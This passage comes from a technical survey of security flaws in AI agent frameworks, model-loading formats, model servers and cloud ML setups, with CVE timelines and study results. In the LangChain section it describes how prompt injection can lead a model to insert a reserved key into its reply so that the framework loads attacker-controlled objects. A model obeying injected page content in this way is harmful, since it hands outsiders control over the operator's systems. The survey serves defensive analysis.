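But the argument works only if everyone who can instruct the agent is trustworthy, and prompt injection lets anyone who writes a page the agent reads instruct it too. An administrator who follows the Langflow developer's advice and restricts code execution to trusted staff is still exposed if one of them asks the agent to summarise a malicious page.

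The argument also depends on the product being reasonably safe as delivered. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) summarises an October 2026 IBM bulletin about a Langflow flaw that gave anyone who contacted the automatic login address a session with full administrator rights. Automatic login was on by default, and an earlier fix had left this route open. Restricting code execution to administrators achieves little if outsiders can gain administrator rights this way. By September 2026, attackers were exploiting another Langflow flaw that required no login (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*).

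Sandboxes are useful even though an attacker may escape from one, because escaping takes additional skill and often a second vulnerability. Many agent projects now offer to run in a container, but Shen and colleagues point out practical limits. A service with millions of users cannot start a new container for every session. A container also gives little protection when the agent's job is to change a database outside it, and somebody still has to decide whether the container may connect to the internet.

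On balance, developers should be responsible for providing safe defaults and a practical way to isolate risky tools, while operators should be responsible for the permissions that only they can set. In the comment, the Langflow developer assigns nearly all of this responsibility to operators, which is too much.

The dispute also affects what a vulnerability scanner reports. If a flaw has a CVE number but the project's developers decline to change the code, the scanner may raise an alert that no upgrade can clear. If the project considers the flaw ineligible for a number, the scanner may raise no alert, though the operator faces the same risk.

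### Recent flaws in LangChain and LangGraph

In December 2025, LangChain's maintainers accepted more of the responsibility for default settings when they fixed CVE-2025-68664. Their advisory, *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (GitHub, 2025), describes a critical flaw in langchain-core, the package on which the rest of LangChain depends. When LangChain saves its own objects, it marks each one with the reserved key "lc", but it did not check whether ordinary data contained the same key. An attacker could therefore write data that LangChain would later load as one of its own objects.

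The default settings allowed one kind of object to make LangChain look up a secret in the environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. Attackers could also create other LangChain objects, some of which open files or send network requests on creation.

The most common attack uses prompt injection to get the model to put the reserved key into the additional fields of its reply. Some of LangChain's streaming functions save and reload those fields automatically. The maintainers list 12 affected uses, including message histories and caches. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it only loaded data that it had saved itself.

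LangChain's maintainers fixed the saving functions in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. They also changed the defaults so that LangChain loads only approved types of object, no longer reads secrets from the environment, and blocks Jinja2 templates, which can run Python code. They acknowledged that the new defaults would break some programs but expected most users to need no changes.

The security company Cyata (2025), which sells tools for controlling AI agents, discovered the flaw and reported it on 4 December. Cyata says the error had gone unnoticed for two and a half years in one of the most closely examined AI frameworks. Reviewers tend to search the loading functions for dangerous code, but this error was a missing step in the saving functions. Earlier research had also concentrated on LangChain's tools and integrations. LangChain paid a $4,000 bounty for the flaw, but its previous awards had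 not exceeded $125, so bug hunters had little financial reason to spend weeks on the core library.

LangGraph, an extension of LangChain for agents that work through many steps, had a related problem. It saves the agent's state as a checkpoint after each step so that the agent can continue after an interruption. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, explains how an attacker could combine two flaws in this mechanism to run commands on the server. LangChain's maintainers also credit Porat with reporting the langchain-core flaw.

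CVE-2025-67644 affects the version of LangGraph that stores checkpoints in SQLite, a small database. Applications can search old checkpoints by their labels, such as a user's name, and LangGraph inserted the label's name directly into an SQL command. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67644 Detail*, this affects only applications that accept label names from untrusted people. In OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, the entry *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) gives a severity score of 7.3, which assumes the attacker has local access.

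CVE-2026-28277 is a flaw in how LangGraph loads checkpoints. A checkpoint in msgpack, a compact data format, could name almost any Python function, and LangGraph would call it while rebuilding the saved state. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), rates the flaw only moderate because an attacker would first need permission to change stored checkpoints. Anyone with that much access has usually caused a serious incident already.

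Porat showed that an attacker can get around this obstacle by using the SQL flaw to make the database return a fake checkpoint alongside the real ones, without storing anything. LangGraph then loads the fake checkpoint and runs the command it contains. The attack works only against teams that host LangGraph themselves with SQLite and let users search the checkpoint history with their own filters. LangChain's hosted service uses a different database and is not vulnerable. A similar flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affected checkpoints stored in Redis, another database.

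| CVE | Part affected | Reported | Fix public by | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain, saving of objects | 4 December 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 19 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | LangGraph, search in SQLite | 19 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | LangGraph, search in Redis | 19 November 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 93 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | LangGraph, msgpack loading | 19 November 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 106 |

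All four took longer than Shen and colleagues' median of 11 days. The maintainers prioritised sensibly, though, since fixing the SQLite search was enough to stop Porat's combined attack on SQLite installations. In March 2026 they wrote that they knew of no practical way to exploit the msgpack flaw in existing deployments. That is reasonable for deployments with the December update, but a team that skipped it could still have both flaws. Porat adds that other researchers found the two flaws independently at around the same time, so attackers could have found them too.

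Upgrading LangGraph doesn't fully remove the msgpack flaw. Version 1.0.10, which the advisory lists as fixed, still loads unregistered types by default and only logs a warning. To block them, an operator has to turn on strict mode, which permits a limited set of types. A scanner that compares version numbers will close its alert after the upgrade even if nobody has turned on strict mode.

The public records also conflict on whether a fix is available. Porat's timeline lists one in version 4.0.1 of a different package, langgraph-checkpoint, but OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* reads "No known patch is public". An operator who relied on the OSV entry could conclude that upgrading would not help.

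In June 2026 a similar flaw was reported in the code that loads checkpoints in JSON, a common text format. Porat had written on 11 June that the JSON route did not lead to code execution. Five days later, OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) described how it could, again for an attacker able to alter stored checkpoints. As with PALChain, the earlier fix had left another route open. The developers fixed the new flaw in version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint package.

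### Can coding agents repair these flaws?

AI tools already help find flaws, and maintainers would benefit if these tools could also repair them. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this on flaws involving a language model. They found 2,888 known flaws in 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities. After reading the records by hand, they judged that a model was involved in 205 of the flaws, and they could reproduce 101 of those.

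For each of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers prepared the vulnerable code, a description of the problem and a working attack script. They gave the code and the description to five coding agents, each run with two different OpenAI models. Two of the agents handle only Python, so they received only 71 of the cases. Five researchers inspected every patch to see whether it closed the flaw and kept the software working, since stopping the attack script was not enough to pass. The inspection took about 500 hours of work.

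| Coding agent | Repaired with GPT-4o | Repaired with GPT-5.2-Codex | Prompt injection flaws repaired with GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 9 of 101 (8.9%) | 54 of 101 (53.5%) | 8 of 28 |
| SWE-agent | 22 of 101 (21.8%) | 49 of 101 (48.5%) | 8 of 28 |
| Aider | 20 of 101 (19.8%) | 39 of 101 (38.6%) | 5 of 28 |
| AutoCodeRover | 9 of 71 (12.7%) | 26 of 71 (36.6%) | 5 of 22 |
| Agentless | 11 of 71 (15.5%) | 25 of 71 (35.2%) | 6 of 22 |

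The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Across all five agents, 16% of attempts succeeded with GPT-4o and 43% with GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from 2025. Newer models may well do better still. But GPT-5.2-Codex's training data may have included some of the published fixes. The researchers rule this out only for GPT-4o, whose training data ends before the flaws became public.

Prompt injection flaws were harder to repair. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the agents repaired a quarter of them, and no agent repaired more than 8 of the 28. Ma and colleagues also contrast OpenHands' 53.5% with its 71.8% on "traditional software vulnerabilities". But the 71.8% comes from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of general programming problems, and the two tests judge success differently. The comparison therefore does not show that flaws involving a model are harder to repair than other security flaws.

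Of the 626 failed attempts, 119 produced no usable patch, for example because the agent couldn't find the faulty code or ran out of budget. The other 507 produced a patch that failed inspection. For nearly all the combinations, over 70% of these rejected patches either still allowed some form of the attack or damaged the software's normal functions.

The researchers give an example of each. A LlamaIndex component for financial questions runs SQL queries written by a model without checking them (CVE-2024-12909). The coding agent wrapped each query in a function from a database library, which is a normal step when handling SQL but does nothing to stop a malicious query. Vanna, a tool that draws charts by running Python code from a model, has a flaw that lets attackers run their own code (CVE-2024-5565). The agent's fix blocked the attack, but it permitted so few operations that ordinary charts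 stopped working too. LangChain's developers faced the same choice with PALChain, so the failures do not simply reflect a lack of programming skill.

A July 2026 revision of the study uses a benchmark called LiLCVE and a narrower definition. The benchmark has 116 flaws, of which 41 are triggered by a model's output and 75 are other flaws in AI software. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, the average success rate on the 41 was 25.8%, and the best combination repaired 22. The researchers also tested patches against variations of the original attack, which makes it harder for a narrow filter to pass.

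In the first version of the experiment, repair attempts cost between $0.26 and $0.72 on average, so a maintainer could afford to request several patches for every report. Someone still has to check which patches work, and for the original 101 cases this took five researchers far longer than it took the agents to write the patches.

### What popular projects can represent

Shen and colleagues chose projects by number of stars, and Ma and colleagues chose components that a bounty platform covers. Both methods favour well-known open-source software, which attracts more bug hunters and tends to have more active maintainers, so the median of 11 days and the 73% success rate are probably better than those of a small, half-abandoned agent project.

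These studies do not cover agents that companies build for their own use, because outsiders have no access to the code or issue trackers. Many of these agents depend on LangChain or a similar framework and inherit its flaws. They will also have flaws of their own in the tools and permissions that the company added.

The results also depend heavily on which projects a study includes. Ma and colleagues found a model involved in 7% of their 2,888 flaws, whereas Shen and colleagues classed 37.1% of theirs as specific to agents. Most of the difference probably arises because Ma and colleagues also included numerical libraries, web servers and model file formats. Unsafe deserialization accounts for 3 of Shen and colleagues' 221 flaws, but 19 of the 205 in which Ma and colleagues found a model involved.

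The study's age also limits it, and Shen and colleagues name this as the main threat to the generality of their findings. They mention MCP only as a recent trend, and the tools that agents use have changed considerably since then. The repair experiment is limited because the researchers had to discard 104 of their 205 flaws. Many of those had vague descriptions or no identifiable version, and maintainers would also find such reports the hardest to act on.

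Both studies also cover only the repair of the code, not how many users went on to upgrade.

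## Flaws in training, model loading, serving and cloud pipelines

Agent frameworks rely on other software to train, store and run models. This software constantly loads files and messages that somebody else created, and many of its worst flaws occur because Python's usual way of loading saved data can also run code.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model is mostly weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program that loads the model also needs a description of its structure, such as the types and order of its layers. Pickle can save both, along with almost any other Python object, which made it convenient for machine-learning libraries.

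*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a program for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some of its instructions create simple values, such as numbers and text. Others import a function by name and call it with inputs from the file. Library developers sometimes need this, for example when an object keeps its weights in a separate file and a function has to read them back in as the object loads.

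Python does not check that the function has anything to do with a model, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command. Python will run that command while rebuilding the object, even if the victim never uses the model. The command has the same permissions as the program that opened the file, which on a training machine often include access to private data and cloud accounts. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

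Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues checked 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. In March 2025, about 44.9% of them contained a pickle model. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most popular. Repositories with both pickle and a safer format had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but these figures do not show which version people loaded.

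### Safer formats

Hugging Face released the safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only weights and a header that describes them, so it has no instructions for Python to execute. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit by Trail of Bits, found that the software did not properly check the header against the size of the data. An attacker could add data to make one file valid in two formats, and two programs might then read it as different models. A company could unknowingly test one model and deploy another, though this is much less serious than running an attacker's commands.

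Running a model requires code that defines its structure as well as its weights. That code usually comes from an installed library, but some users download it from the same place as the weights. They are then running a stranger's Python code, and a safe format for the weights does not protect them from it.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular libraries save models. The table combines its results with Kellas and colleagues' description of safetensors.

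| Format | What the file contains | Can it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle (PyTorch, scikit-learn) | Whole model | Yes, by design |
| Pickle with PyTorch's restricted loader | Weights | The loader allows only approved functions |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Calculation steps and weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive in safe mode | Whole model, described in JSON | The loader blocks embedded Python code |
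| ONNX | Calculation steps and weights | The format allows only predefined operations |
| safetensors | Weights | No |

Researchers disagree about how risky some model formats are. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX among the formats that let attackers inject code. Kellas and colleagues write that attackers could abuse some ONNX and SavedModel operations in specific settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack.

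Digregorio and colleagues examined loaders that promise to load complete models securely, and found six previously unknown flaws that each let an attacker run code. Some were in the safe mode of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and received the first CVE numbers for that feature (the Keras entry describes what safe mode is supposed to do). Even when the file is JSON text, a loader that rebuilds a whole model has to read component names from the file and create those components. If an attacker can choose a dangerous component, the result is the same as with pickle. LangGraph's JSON checkpoints had a similar weakness. The researchers also surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-related names and claims in documentation made people trust these loaders more than they should.

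### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch's developers could not simply abandon pickle because users had too many models saved in it. In November 2022 they added a setting called weights_only. When it is on, the loader can import and call only a short list of approved functions, which are enough to rebuild ordinary weights.

The setting was off by default until version 2.6. PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in a forum post, *BC-Breaking Change*, which called the old default "inherently unsafe". The post cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sabotaged training on a large cluster, partly by hiding malicious code in checkpoints (saved copies of a model). A company therefore can't assume that a file is harmless because someone inside the company made it.

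Restricted loading does not work for every model. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on the approved list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. The text-processing library flair turns the restriction off so that its own models will load, and someone who calls flair's loading function may never find out that the restriction is off.

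Users can also turn off the weights_only restriction themselves. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* reproduces the error message shown when the loader rejects a file. The first remedy listed is to set weights_only to False, with a warning to do this only for a file from a trusted source. The other is to approve each blocked function individually, which requires some idea of what the function does, so users in a hurry will probably choose the first.

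Kellas and colleagues propose a more flexible list. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions that library's models need. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and slowed loading by about 2.6%. About a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load, and their users would again be tempted to turn the protection off.

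### Two ways around the restriction

Security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands even with PyTorch's weights_only setting turned on, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affects every version up to 2.5.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and 9.3 under version 4. PyTorch's documentation had presented the setting as safe, so the flaw exposed users who had followed the security advice.

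The unrestricted loader is just as dangerous, but PyTorch's developers do not regard that as a vulnerability. The project's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. As a result, a scanner that looks for CVEs will report an old version of PyTorch but not a program that runs the newest version with the restriction turned off.

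PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed CVE-2025-32434. Weekly Project News dates that release to 29 January 2025, 79 days before the advisory came out on 18 April. Anyone who installs PyTorch directly had to upgrade to at least 2.6.0 and restart their programs. The release also turned the restriction on by default, which could stop older model files from loading. A team could turn the restriction off to load them, but this would also let an ordinary malicious pickle file work. Operators can prevent this with an environment variable that forces the restriction on throughout a program, if they accept that some models will not load.

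People who install PyTorch through a Linux distribution such as Debian depend on that distribution for the fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to a December 2025 notice from Debian's long-term support team. If the notice announced the corrected package, as such notices usually do, users of the older Debian versions that team supports waited more than seven months after the advisory for the fix.

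Zhou found a second flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), a malicious file can corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and users had to upgrade again, to version 2.10.0. A Debian bug report lists the distribution's package of version 2.6.0, the release that fixed the first flaw, as vulnerable to the second.

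GitHub's record of the second flaw lists the affected package as "pytorch", but developers install PyTorch from PyPI as "torch". A scanner that relied only on this record would miss the flaw on a machine with torch 2.9. *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), in the Python community's PyPA Advisory Database, has the correct name. A scanner may therefore need more than one database, even for a package as widely used as PyTorch.

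Restricted loading is still worth using because it blocks the simplest attacks, so an attacker needs a flaw in the loader itself. But PyTorch's documentation warns that memory corruption may still be possible and that a file can still crash the program. For files from strangers, safetensors is the better choice where it is available.

### The same flaw in related projects

Upgrading PyTorch fixes a flaw in PyTorch for any program that uses it. Many AI projects also have flaws in their own code, and a fix in one project does nothing for another with the same mistake. Dong and colleagues looked for such repetition in 251 public vulnerabilities from 18 AI infrastructure projects, all disclosed since January 2024. For 232 of these, the public records explained how an attacker could trigger the flaw. The strongest patterns were:

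| Flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that use up a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery through an attacker's web address | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

The numbers are small and cover only published flaws, so they show that the same mistakes recur but not how many of the study's 688 repositories contain them. Recurrence is plausible, though, because these projects do similar jobs. Six of the seven popular training frameworks that the researchers compared could resume interrupted training from a checkpoint, and six could use vLLM.

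The fine-tuning tools LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift both open an adapter file without a safety check. LLaMA-Factory's web interface passes the adapter's location through a chain of function calls to PyTorch's loader (CVE-2025-53002). The ms-swift interface puts the location into an operating-system command, which starts a separate program that loads the adapter. An analysis tool that follows function calls would be unable to trace the location past that command, and a search for copied code might find nothing because the two projects wrote this part differently.

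Users of ms-swift therefore remain exposed even after LLaMA-Factory is fixed. Scanners link CVE-2025-53002 to LLaMA-Factory, so they raise no alert on a machine that runs ms-swift. Anyone who reads the advisory learns which mistake to look for in similar tools, so publishing a flaw in one project can increase the danger to the others until someone checks them.

Dong and colleagues built a tool called InfraScope to do that checking. It starts from a known vulnerability and uses a language model to describe how an attacker triggers it and which check is missing. It then divides another project's code into modules by function, such as model loading or the web interface, and first searches those that resemble the vulnerable part of the original project. Finally, it tries to confirm each suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the software in an isolated container.

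The researchers tested InfraScope with eight known vulnerabilities on 20 projects. They compared it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner. People then judged which reports were correct and counted 69 real flaws among all the candidates.

| Tool | Reports | Correct reports | Share of reports correct | Share of the 69 flaws found |
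|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 77.4% | 34.8% |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38.5% | 14.5% |

InfraScope raised far fewer false alarms than Claude Code and processed less than a seventh as much text, but it did not find more flaws. It missed 45 of the 69, and the share it missed may be higher, since the 69 include only flaws that came up as candidates. It missed them mainly because it looks for close variants of the known vulnerability, while the other two tools look for any flaw of the same general type. It also stopped after three rounds of inspection per project, so it never reached some of the relevant files. GPT-SoVITS, a voice-cloning program, had the most missed flaws. When allowed more rounds, InfraScope reported them after the eighth, at about three times the cost.

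The tool raised the seven false alarms mainly because it misidentified who controls an input. For example, it flagged a component of IsaacSim, Nvidia's robot simulator, for running code from a notebook, although the component is meant to run the user's code. LangChain's and Langflow's developers have argued with human bug hunters over who controls an input, so better code analysis alone will not settle the question.

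The choice of projects also favoured the tool, because Dong and colleagues selected popular or actively maintained software with similar counterparts. The results therefore do not show how often a published flaw has a similar one in other software. They report more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities across this test and a separate study of OpenClaw. Maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers.

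The flaw in LLaMA-Factory was the most productive starting point. It led to 12 of the correct findings, which were in ms-swift, BentoML (a tool for serving models) and Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge. Attackers can search the same way. They need only one project that its developers have not checked, so missing two thirds of the flaws matters much less to them than to defenders, who have to find every copy of the mistake.

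### Messaging code in model servers

Pickle can be dangerous even without a model file. A large model often runs as several processes on different GPUs or machines, and these exchange messages. Some model servers send these messages with the ZeroMQ library. Its Python version, pyzmq, includes a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. If the connection requires no login, anyone who can reach it over the network can send a message that runs code on the server.

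Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Its report *ShadowMQ* describes how the company then found nearly identical code in other model servers. Developers had copied some of it directly. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular model server, begins with the note "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both for its Max Server.

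| Server | CVE | Developers' response | What operators had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 | Upgrade Llama Stack |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine without the flaw the default (disclosed May 2025) | Upgrade vLLM and stop using the old engine |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message (disclosed May 2025) | Upgrade TensorRT-LLM |
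| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 | Upgrade Max Server |
| SGLang | None when Oligo reported | Released incomplete fixes | Block outside access to the connection |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None when Oligo reported | Released no fix | Block outside access or stop using it |

Seven months passed between Meta's fix and the disclosure of the vLLM flaw. During that time, anyone who understood Meta's flaw could have searched other servers for it. Some operators may also have underestimated the flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives it two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. A company that hurries only for high and critical flaws could have treated it as routine if its scanner displayed the lower score.

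The fixes also differ in strength. Meta and Modular removed pickle from the exchange, so a message can no longer make Python call arbitrary functions. Nvidia added an authentication code to each message, which only a program with the right secret key can produce. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but if the server still unpickles messages after checking them, an attacker who steals the key can run code as before. A team that had deliberately chosen vLLM's old engine could install the new version and remain vulnerable, like the LangGraph users who upgraded without turning on strict mode.

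Operators of SGLang and Sarathi-Serve could not fix the flaw by upgrading, and most scanners would not have flagged it because it had no CVE number. Oligo recommends restricting these connections to specific internal network addresses, which reduces the danger whether or not a fix exists. SGLang later received a CVE for a flaw of the same kind. *CVE-2026-3059*, from the security site CypherByte, describes unauthenticated messages that reach pickle in the server's multimodal component. It lists a severity score of 9.8 and no confirmed attacks.

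Many companies buy a product that contains a model server, and only the vendor can replace a vulnerable version. The customer may not know that the product uses vLLM, and so would not recognise a vLLM advisory as relevant.

### Hubs and registries

A model registry stores models and tracks their versions, and a hub does the same for the public. Either can spread one malicious file to many machines. If an attacker can replace a pickle model in a company's registry, every server that loads it will run the attacker's code, even if the servers have no unpatched flaws. MLflow is often used as a registry. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) describes it as software for trusted internal use that now runs on wider company networks. Whoever runs the registry has to upgrade it and control who can write to it.

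Some hubs run code by design. PyTorch Hub, for example, fetches a script from the model developer's GitHub repository instead of storing the model itself, and the script downloads and assembles the model. Digregorio and colleagues explain that PyTorch's developers maintain an official list of models, but anyone who loads a model outside the list has to judge the script themselves.

Orca describes a technique called Model Namespace Reuse, in which someone registers the name of a deleted account on a model hub and publishes a malicious model under the trusted model's old name. A program that loads the model by name will then download the malicious one. No package update fixes this. Google began checking daily for models whose original account had disappeared. A company can protect itself against a later substitution by keeping its own copy of the model or requesting one exact revision, although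 pinning a package to one version can preserve an old flaw.

### What cloud customers still have to secure

Cloud services such as Amazon SageMaker take over part of this work. In general, the provider maintains the data centres, the physical machines and the software that runs the service. The customer decides who has access, how to set up the network and which packages and models to install. Amazon can fix a flaw in SageMaker without its customers' help, but it will not upgrade an old version of PyTorch that a data scientist installed in a notebook.

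The division is less clear when the provider's default is the problem. In April 2026, according to Orca, researchers disclosed that agents on Google's Vertex AI had such broad default permissions that someone who took over an agent could steal its credentials and reach the owner's data. Google updated its documentation and recommended that customers set up a more limited account for each agent, which protects only the customers who do so.

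Orca based its report on scans of more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Its headline finding on SageMaker is that 80% of the organisations using it keep all five of the main insecure default settings. This cannot be correct as stated, because the report's own figures for the individual settings are lower:

| Default setting on SageMaker notebooks | Organisations that keep it |
|---|---|
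| No encryption with a key from Amazon's key service | 78.3% |
| Administrator ("root") access for notebook users | 75.8% |
| Direct internet access | 74.6% |
| No private network of the customer's own | 70.8% |
| No requirement for the newer metadata service | 47.9% |

At most 47.9% of organisations can have left all five settings unchanged, because only 47.9% left the last one unchanged. The 80% may refer to organisations that left at least one setting unchanged, but Orca does not say so. The figures for individual settings are more useful, and suggest that most SageMaker customers in Orca's data leave most of these settings unchanged, though companies that pay for a cloud scanner may not be typical.

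Some of these settings let an attacker do more after exploiting a package flaw, although they do not create the flaws themselves. If a data scientist opens a malicious model in a notebook that runs PyTorch 2.5, the attacker's code starts with the notebook's permissions. If the notebook has root access, the code can change system files, install other programs and interfere with security software. If the notebook has direct internet access, the code can download tools and send the company's data to an outside server. The company could limit those connections by using a private network with strict rules of its own.

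The metadata service matters more for another type of flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a program fetch a web address. The service is an internal address from which a cloud machine can obtain temporary credentials for the customer's account. Its older version answers any simple request, so the attacker may be able to read the credentials without running any code. The newer version, IMDSv2, requires the program to obtain a token first, which such an attacker usually cannot do. Orca notes that an unprotected metadata service enabled the theft of credentials in the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One. IMDSv2 helps much less against the malicious model, because code running on the notebook can request a token like any other program.

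Encryption also does little in this scenario, because it does not stop malicious code in a notebook from reading files that the notebook is allowed to open. The provider encrypts stored data with its own keys by default, as Orca explains in its report, although Orca also writes that a missing customer key "leaves data exposed at rest". A customer's own key gives the customer more control and better records of who used it.

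The attacker's reach depends most on the notebook's permissions in the cloud account. Orca found notebooks with administrator privileges over the account in 6.3% of organisations using SageMaker. One malicious model file loaded in such a notebook could give an attacker control of everything the company runs in that account. Most other companies can limit the damage, including from undiscovered flaws, by giving each notebook access only to the data its project needs.

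Orca also examined the names of the storage buckets where SageMaker keeps training data and models. The old default name consists of the word "sagemaker", the region and the customer's account number, so an outsider can guess it. The report gives the share of organisations with such a bucket as 86% in its summary and year-on-year comparison, but as 92.9% in the SageMaker chapter. The second number is also Orca's figure for missing customer encryption keys on Vertex AI, so it may be a copying error. An attacker who guesses the name doesn't gain access to the bucket, but can test it for weak permissions. If those permissions allow outsiders to write, the attacker can replace a stored model with a malicious one and wait for a notebook to load it.

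Amazon has since added random characters to the default name, but existing buckets keep their old names, and Orca reports that many customers still use predictable names for new ones. Between Orca's 2024 and 2026 reports, the share of SageMaker organisations with root access fell from 98% to 75.8%, and the share without IMDSv2 fell from 77% to 47.9%. The scanned companies may have changed between the reports, so these figures do not prove that individual customers corrected their settings. Orca says customers can disable root access and enable IMDSv2 on existing notebooks without downtime, which makes these changes easier than many package upgrades.

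## Tests of applications written by AI

The 2026 survey in which Orca Security described its SageMaker customers also states that 51.5% of organisations "have adopted AI to build custom applications". This figure almost certainly counts organisations with applications that use AI, such as a support chatbot that sends questions to a model, whether or not AI wrote the code. The earlier edition, Orca Security's *2024 State of AI Security Report* (2024), gave an equivalent figure of 56% and defined custom applications as "company-specific AI solutions addressing a specific use case". The 2026 figure also appears in a chapter on the adoption of models, agents and AI packages, while code generation has its own section.

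An AI-written application is one whose code a model mostly generated. It may contain no AI, as with a hairdresser's booking page, and a chatbot that programmers wrote by hand does not count. Orca's closest figure on AI-written code is that 33% of organisations that use AI have deployed GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. This does not show how much code Copilot wrote or how much of that code customers now use.

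An AI-written application can become vulnerable in two ways. The model may write flawed code, such as a page that shows another customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the web address. If no other program contains that code, the flaw normally gets no CVE number, no outside developer releases a fix, and a scanner that compares version numbers finds nothing. Or the model may choose a package version with a known CVE. A fix then usually exists and a scanner can raise an alert, but the application is unpatched from the day it is deployed.

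### Package versions that models choose

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 Python packages. The models had to answer with code and note each package's version beside the line that imports it. The researchers then looked up every version in the OSV database. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers included at least one version with a known CVE. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% had a flaw rated high or critical.

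The models mostly chose old versions, and the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. They also tended to choose the same versions. For requests, a package that fetches web pages, 75% of the answers gave version 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. The models probably chose older versions because a version that has been in use for years appears in far more tutorials and project files than a new one. They could in principle have avoided the vulnerable versions, since 72% to 91% of the CVEs were public before their training data ended.

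These shares overstate the risk somewhat. Wang and colleagues used only packages with at least one known vulnerability, and where a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026. The vulnerable version they recorded most often was Django 6.0.1, a release of the web framework, which appeared 400 times across all ten models. Django's developers published it in January 2026, but the training data of nine of the ten models had ended by August 2025, so those models are very unlikely to have chosen it. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of packages, so filling in the rest had little effect on its results, and 46.2% of its answers still contained a vulnerable version.

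Many of the old versions also no longer install alongside current software, so they would have caused an error before anyone could use them. Only 7.6% to 26.3% of the answers had a vulnerable version and code that still installed and passed an automatic check of how it used the packages. A developer would have had little reason to recheck those answers.

The researchers repeated the test with an added instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. In another variant, they looked up the safest version of each package and put it in the prompt.

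| Model | Released | Answers with a vulnerable version | With an instruction to avoid CVEs | With safe versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% |
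| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

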